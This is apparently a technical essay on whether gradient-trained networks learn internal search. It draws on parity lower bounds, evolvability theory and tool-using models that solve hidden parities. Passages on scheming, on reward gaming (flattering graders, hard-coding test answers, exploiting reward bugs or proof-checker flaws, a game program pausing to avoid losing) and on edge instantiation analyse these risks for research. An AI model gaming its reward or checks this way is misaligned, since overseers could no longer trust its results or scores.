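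In *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, Vendrov argues that gradient descent is unlikely to produce networks that search internally. A search is often the shortest program for a task, which is why human programmers like it. But a network can do only a fixed amount of computation for each output, for example 50 consecutive steps of 100 million multiplications each. The more of this it uses to compare candidates, the less it has left for better rules of thumb.

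One reply to Vendrov is that he defines search too narrowly. Human problem-solvers compare few candidates and rely mostly on subproblems and analogies, and risk arguments are about general problem-solving of this kind. Another reply is that simple behaviours take up more of the space of possible weights, so training tends to find them even if it never measures simplicity. Vendrov's point about the budget doesn't depend on training being local, because a global search over the same network's weights would have the same budget and might also return a collection of rules of thumb.

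### Random networks that fit the data

Locality would matter much less if gradient descent produced roughly the same kind of network as a random choice among all networks that fit the data. One can test this, in principle, with *guess and check*, which draws random weights until a network fits the training examples. According to the *volume hypothesis*, most weights that fit the examples also do well on new inputs, so guess and check would generalize without gradient descent.

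*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes conflicting experimental results. Chiang and colleagues found that the two methods generalize about equally well. Peleg and Hein then identified confounding factors in that study and found that gradient descent generalizes better, especially in wide networks.

Alexander and colleagues study the question in a simplified model, where the learner has to reconstruct a matrix from a few measurements by writing it as a product of other matrices. They prove that, for linear networks and some nonlinear ones, guess and check gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it does no better than random weights that ignore the data. For linear networks with suitably scaled weights, they also prove that guess and check improves with depth until it is perfect. Gradient descent generalized well throughout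 their experiments.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a positive result for ordinary ReLU networks. Suppose that a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ computes the target, and that the learner draws a larger one, of width $W$ and depth $D$, uniformly from all those that fit the examples. Apart from logarithmic factors and the numbers of inputs and outputs, the learner then needs on the order of

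$$w\,d\,W\,D$$

examples. With $w=10$, $d=2$, $W=1{,}000$ and $D=10$, that is about 200,000, although the large network has around nine million weights. The reason is that a large network can contain the small one in an enormous number of ways, since many of the extra weights hardly affect the output. Networks that fit the examples but fail elsewhere take up much less space. A weaker guarantee holds even if an adversary changes some of the labels.

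Parity satisfies the conditions of this theorem because a network with one hidden layer, with about as many units as bits, can compute it. The number of examples needed for a random choice to succeed therefore grows only as a power of the number of bits. With enough examples, almost every network that fits them computes the parity correctly on nearly all new inputs, so choosing one of these networks at random would work on a large parity, where ordinary gradient descent fails.

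That random choice is hard to make. Once the examples determine the parity, a given network can fit at most one of the $2^n$ possible parities, so a random guess fits with probability at most $2^{-n}$, averaged over all parities. For 100 bits, guess and check needs about $10^{30}$ guesses. Theorems about random networks describe what a typical fitting network does, but they don't show that gradient descent can reach one.

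Where training succeeds, these results are relevant to risk arguments that count goals. If gradient descent behaved like a random draw from the weights that perform well, the chance of getting a schemer would depend on what share of those weights produce schemers. Counting the goals that would motivate scheming doesn't measure that share, because some goals might be compatible with far more settings of the weights than others. The evidence so far comes from small experiments and simplified theory, and none of it measures these shares for a model that has goals.

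### Partial credit for gaming and for honest work

The theorems rule out some dangerous outcomes. Suppose a bug gives the maximum reward to any answer containing a particular 40-bit string. A model that writes random strings would produce the right one about once in a trillion attempts, and near misses would earn nothing. A global search over policies would find this exploit, but reinforcement learning wouldn't, unless the model had another way to work out the string.

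Many ways of gaming a reward, however, can be learned in small steps that each earn more reward, and gradient methods are good at learning this way. If human graders slightly prefer answers that agree with them, a model that agrees slightly more often earns slightly more reward. A program that has to pass ten tests can hard-code the answer to one test, then to a second, and gain a point each time. Enough of these steps may lead to the kind of extreme solution that edge instantiation predicts, without a global search.

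Partial progress towards the behaviour that the designers want may not reduce the loss. Suppose the correct answer is the parity of 20 bits hidden among 100, and the training data also contain a feature that matches the answer 90% of the time. This feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, so training finds it almost immediately. To improve from 90% to 100% accuracy, the network would have to find the parity, which is infeasible. If the feature becomes uncorrelated with the answer after training, accuracy falls to 50%. Similarly, transformers trained on the star-shaped graphs learned to look up the next connection and never learned to plan.

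A global search for the best score would have been safer in this example, because the intended rule scores higher than the shortcut, but more dangerous with the 40-bit bug, because the exploit scores higher than doing the task as intended. A weak search protects against faulty rewards only when exploiting them is hard to learn in small steps, and it does not guarantee that the system will learn what its designers intended.

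### What cannot evolve

Evolution is a common analogy in these arguments because it is a local search that produced optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues note that humans care about things like food, community and mating rather than about spreading their genes, and that some decide not to have children. They say the analogy wouldn't stand up to intense scrutiny, but they offer it as an illustration, and perhaps as proof, that a local search can produce optimizers whose goals differ from what it selected for.

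Leslie Valiant introduced a mathematical model, *evolvability*, in which one can prove what evolution is unable to find. An organism is a function $r$ that maps conditions $x$ to responses between $-1$ and $1$, and an ideal function $f$ gives the best response. The organism's performance is

$$\mathbb{E}_x[f(x)\,r(x)] .$$

In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants, and selection chooses among them by their estimated performance. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal function in the class with polynomial numbers of generations, variants and trials.

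Performance in this model is a correlation, so estimating it amounts to a correlational query. As Reyzin notes, anything evolvable is therefore also learnable from such queries. Vitaly Feldman proved the converse, and *Classification Under Misspecification* (2020) states the resulting equivalence, that a class is evolvable if and only if it can be learned from correlational queries. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) shows that the equivalence still holds when the ideal function slowly changes.

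Parity therefore can't evolve, as *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013) also concludes. With a million variants per generation, the roughly $10^{24}$ queries counted earlier for 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001 would take about $10^{18}$ generations. An organism that reproduced every hour would have had only about $4\times10^{13}$ generations since the Earth formed.

Evolution can also fail on functions that look more natural than parity. A *monotone DNF* is a list of alternatives, such as "A and B, or C and D and E", in which giving an input another feature never changes the output from true to false. Valiant had shown that a single combination of features can evolve when all inputs are equally likely, and in 2009 he asked whether such lists can too. *Non-Evolvability of Monotone DNF under the Uniform Distribution* (Foroughmand-Araabi, Goliaei and Golla, 2026) proves that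 no evolutionary process with polynomial resources reaches 99% accuracy on all of them.

Unlike parity, these functions give a learner partial credit, because every relevant feature correlates with the right response. But in the hard cases, when none of the alternatives applies, the features in any small group look almost like independent coin flips, so estimates of performance reveal very little about which features belong together. A local search may therefore make early progress without learning the whole function. Foroughmand-Araabi and colleagues add that their theorem leaves open whether an efficient algorithm could learn these functions from ordinary labelled examples.

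Gradient descent on the squared loss also depends only on correlational queries, so the same limits apply to it when its gradients have limited precision. Eyes could evolve because a patch of light-sensitive cells is already useful, and gradient descent also needs intermediate steps that are useful on their own. But the equivalence ignores polynomial factors, so one process could still be a billion times as efficient as the other.

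The theorem therefore can't settle disputes about how closely training resembles evolution. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, considers evolution a bad analogy for how AI capabilities will grow. Animals go through billions of steps of learning during their lives, but in his account everything they learned disappears when their generation dies. Selection changes the next generation only slightly. A training run, by contrast, keeps what it has learned in the weights from one step to the next.

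## Do the limits on training bind the trained system's own search?

A language model trained by gradient descent can find a large hidden parity in under a second if it can write and run code, even though gradient descent itself can't find one. The lower bounds apply only to training a network's weights on inputs and final labels, not to what the trained system can work out from the same examples.

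### A hidden parity on 64 bits

Suppose the label is the parity of an unknown subset of 64 bits. As in the earlier calculation for 30 bits, a batch would need about $2^{64}$ examples ($1.8\times10^{19}$), as many as there are possible inputs, to reduce the sampling noise to the size of the gradient's signal.

Given 80 labelled examples, a model that can run programs can perform Gaussian elimination on them with a dozen lines of Python, adding one equation to another at most about 5,000 times. By the earlier count of wrong sets, the chance that 80 examples leave more than one possible answer is below $2^{64-80}=2^{-16}$, or about one in 65,000.

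None of the model's weights change during this. The subset appears in the program's output and is no longer available to the model after the conversation ends unless something saves it. Once the model has found the subset, it can also put the parity into a network, either by writing down the weights of the zigzag directly or by generating any number of worked solutions and training on them. Tsilivis and colleagues proved for a simplified transformer that such training can end with a network that outputs the parity in a single step.

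### Inferring hidden rules from examples

*InductionBench* (2025), an early test of this ability, asked language models to infer string transformations from input-output pairs and reported that the models failed on even the simplest class. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, got much better results by asking for a program instead of an answer.

The tasks include parities on 100 bits, with 200 labelled examples. A language model receives 100 of the examples and generates up to five Python programs. A separate procedure runs the programs on the other 100 examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors. The table gives percent accuracy on new inputs. For training and fine-tuning, it gives the accuracy of the best of three models with one to two billion weights.

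| Method | All 100 bits | 3 hidden bits | 10 hidden bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 52.2 | 54.3 | 51.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 51.2 | 51.0 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5-Thinking gives the label, no tools | 82 | 47 | 47 |
| GPT-5-Thinking gives the label, with tools | 99 | 75 | 79 |
| GPT-5-Thinking writes a program, no tools | 100 | 50.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5-Thinking writes a program, with tools | 100 | 100 | 100 |

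For ten hidden bits, the model's reasoning shows that it set up the linear system modulo 2 and solved it. There are $1.7\times10^{13}$ sets of ten bits among 100, so five guesses at the set would almost certainly have failed. The model instead guessed a method that works for every set. It needed a little more than plain elimination, because 100 random equations in 100 unknowns have a unique solution only about 29% of the time. In most other cases they leave two or four candidates, and the true set can be recognized because it has ten bits while the others usually have around 50.

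Without tools, the model would have to do the elimination in writing, which means copying out hundreds of thousands of bits, but Singhal and colleagues limited it to 20,000 tokens. With tools, the model scored 79% on direct labelling, as we would expect if it solved the system for 58% of the inputs and guessed on the rest.

Tools don't help an agent that uses them to run gradient descent. Two general-purpose machine-learning agents, built on the same model and also able to run code, scored 50.1% and 49.2% on ten hidden bits. They searched over standard ways of training a predictor and returned the predictor, so their results were limited by what that training could learn. More data didn't help ordinary training either. A network with 75 million weights fitted 100,000 examples almost perfectly but got 50.7% of new ones right.

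In a harder task, the input is a row of cells, a fixed rule updates every cell from its neighbours, and the label is the parity of the updated row. GPT-5-Thinking first tried simple parities and then a linear system, which can't work because the rule involves products of neighbouring bits. It then tested other features, such as the bits at the ends and the number of switches between 0 and 1, and found a formula that fitted perfectly. The label is the number of switches from 0 to 1, plus the last bit, modulo 2. Testing each failed hypothesis took one run of a program, whereas a gradient would not have shown that the linear rule's failure was informative.

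### How a locally trained network comes to search

Gradient descent can teach a network a procedure like elimination because each step is easy to learn. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) shows how much a very weak model can learn this way. The model generates a sequence of zeros and ones, and each new token is the output of one threshold unit applied to the input and all previous tokens.

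A circuit of $T$ threshold units then becomes a text of $T$ tokens, one per unit. If the training texts include the output of every unit, predicting each token is a separate linear classification problem, which simple algorithms can solve efficiently. So even this model can learn any efficiently computable function from suitable worked examples, as Wies and colleagues had shown for a more powerful network.

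Parity needs surprisingly few steps. Let $s$ be the number of ones among the hidden bits, and suppose that $s$ is at most 63. The model can write $s$ in binary, starting with the largest digit:

$$b_5=[s\ge32],\quad b_4=[s-32b_5\ge16],\quad\dots,\quad b_0=[s-32b_5-\dots-2b_1\ge1],$$

where a bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If $s=37$, the tokens are 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the last one is the parity. For $n$ bits this takes about $\log_2 n$ tokens, compared with about $n$ for the pairwise products.

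These steps reveal the hidden set to the learner, so they can't help it learn an unknown parity. But the theorem also covers elimination itself, treated as a function whose input is 80 labelled examples and one new input, 5,264 bits in all, and whose output is the new label. A computer can evaluate this function quickly, so the model can learn it from worked eliminations on *other* hidden sets. The trained model can then find a set that never occurred in training. However, an elimination written out unit by unit would take at least some hundreds of thousands of tokens. Malach calls the length of this working *length complexity* and notes that data with such long working may be expensive or impossible to get.

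Searching is also a procedure, and training can teach it in the same way. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The training data were written records of depth-first search, which follows one line of attempts to its end and then backs up to the last choice. They trained a second model of the same size only on correct solutions and had it produce many independent attempts at test time.

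With equal computation, the searching model did better on Sudoku, where one wrong entry can make all the later ones wrong, and the other model did better on CountDown. On CountDown, the searching model had copied the recorded search's fixed order and its mistakes.

Reinforcement learning then raised the searching model's score on CountDown to nearly 70%, while the depth-first search it had imitated solved only 57% of the puzzles. Qin and colleagues found that the model now used strategies absent from the training records. The other model got 42% right on the first attempt, but its attempts became so alike that extra ones helped little. A locally trained system can thus learn a better search than any it was shown, at least on small puzzles where the reward is exact.

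In game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero, engineers write the tree search by hand, and a network estimates which moves deserve attention and who is likely to win. The search looks many moves ahead and usually picks a better move than the network alone would. Gradient descent then trains the network to predict the search's choice, and the improved network guides the next search. Each update is a small local step, but its target comes from a search that compares thousands of positions.

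Agents that write software search by editing a program, running the tests and trying again, so the record of what failed is in files and error messages. Part of this search may also happen inside the network. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal states and could predict the outcome of edits up to about 25 steps before the agent made them. Accuracy that far ahead was only somewhat above chance, and it doesn't have to reflect planning, since internal states that encode how hard the task is would allow the same prediction.

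### A proof of 17 million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Claude could not have memorized this proof from training examples, because no proof was known.

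The search took months of repeated, expert-guided work by Alpöge, according to a Quanta Magazine report cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The report contrasts this work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from one prompt each. In an earlier attempt that Anthropic describes, Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but produced a different new result.

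Like the parity programs, the proof was much easier to check than to find. Mathematics suits this kind of search because every candidate can be checked reliably.

### A search that exploits its score

A search can find the flaw in an unreliable verdict. In 2013 the computer scientist Tom Murphy wrote a program that plays Nintendo games by simulating various button presses a short way ahead and keeping those that raise a score. The program derives the score from a recording of a person playing, by noting which numbers in the game's memory tend to go up. In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly, and just before it would have lost, it paused the game indefinitely, which avoided the drop in score that losing would have caused.

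The corresponding trick in mathematics would be to make a proof checker accept a false proof. When AI models started finding bugs in Lean's checkers in 2026, some people worried that agents would exploit such a bug to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls the concern theoretical and says he has not seen an agent try this without explicit instructions. He had just written a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. The Lean community ran the Riemann proof through this checker and several others, so an exploit would have had to work on all of them.

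### What still binds

Cryptographic hardness and NP-hardness apply to every efficient learner, including a trained model that runs programs. Deciding whether an arbitrary statement has a proof of a given length is NP-hard, and finding one very long proof doesn't provide an efficient method for finding every proof.

For noisy parity, the limit begins to matter as the number of bits grows. With 64 bits and 10% of the labels wrong, Gaussian elimination fails if applied directly, but an agent can pick 64 examples at random, solve for the parity and test the answer on the rest. All 64 labels are correct with probability $0.9^{64}$, about one in 850. Some picks also give equations with no unique solution, so the agent needs about 3,000 attempts, which a laptop can do in seconds. With 1,000 bits, the same method takes about $2\times10^{46}$ attempts, and the known faster algorithms are also far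 too slow.

Long before these limits, a trained system's search runs into the limits of its own ideas. In the setup of Singhal and colleagues, suppose that each proposed program is good with probability $p$. Then $k$ independent proposals all miss with probability

$$(1-p)^k ,$$

so the search needs on the order of $1/p$ tries. Training determines $p$. On the task with the updated row of cells, GPT-5-Thinking got 100% and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 52.9%, although both had tools and the same kind of data.

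Small departures from familiar rules also lower $p$. Given 200 examples in which the label marked 100-digit primes, GPT-5-Thinking wrote a standard primality test. When the label instead marked whether the number plus 47 was prime, accuracy dropped to 80.6%. A program that tried every shift up to 100 would have found the rule.

In the last task, the label is the parity of the input's SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit summary that looks random, and no method did better than chance. The failure wasn't cryptographic, because the function has no secret key. A few lines of Python compute it, and the procedure would have accepted them at once if the model had proposed them. If a secret key had been mixed into the input, proposing the right algorithm would not have been enough without the key.

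A learner that chooses its own inputs can make better use of its hypotheses. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) describes a method that keeps a weighted list of candidate programs and picks the inputs that best distinguish them. On CodeARC, a test in which an agent queries a hidden function, this raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points. The remaining errors came partly from the language model's poor initial estimates of which programs were likely.

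### How strong a search edge instantiation needs

Yudkowsky thinks such a search need not be very close to global before edge instantiation, the tendency of top-scoring solutions to be extreme, becomes a practical problem. For example, an agent might accept any plan that is good enough and still end up with an extreme one because a subroutine that suggests plans was minimising its own disk use. He says the problem is much less severe for weaker agents, but he worries that an agent may behave normally while it can find only ordinary plans and stop doing so once it can search a wider range.

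The search's dependence on proposed plans is a reason to worry less about strange optima. If an agent samples $k$ plans from a model that mostly generates ordinary ones, and picks the plan with the highest score, it picks a type of plan that has probability $p$ per draw with probability at most $kp$. With five draws, the chance of picking a one-in-a-million type of plan is at most five in a million, however high it scores. On this view, a search has to be very broad before strange optima appear, and a model trained on human text would rarely generate a plan to fill the world with tiny smiling faces.

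This bound holds for independent draws from a fixed model, but reinforcement learning changes the model. If the odds of a rewarded plan double each round, as the odds of long answers did in the parity experiments, a plan that starts at odds of one in a million reaches even odds after 20 rounds. An extreme option can also be common from the start. Murphy's program looked only a short way ahead, but it could still find the pause button because pausing took a single press.

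A single proposal can also contain a search. GPT-5-Thinking needed at most five programs to find one set among $1.7\times10^{13}$, because the programs came from a method that handled all the sets at once. An agent with a badly specified goal could likewise propose only a few plans, including one to run an optimiser on the score. Yudkowsky raises this possibility for agents that settle for a good enough result, since building a maximiser may be an easy way to get one. He considers it an open problem to specify an agent that neither tries too hard nor creates something that does.
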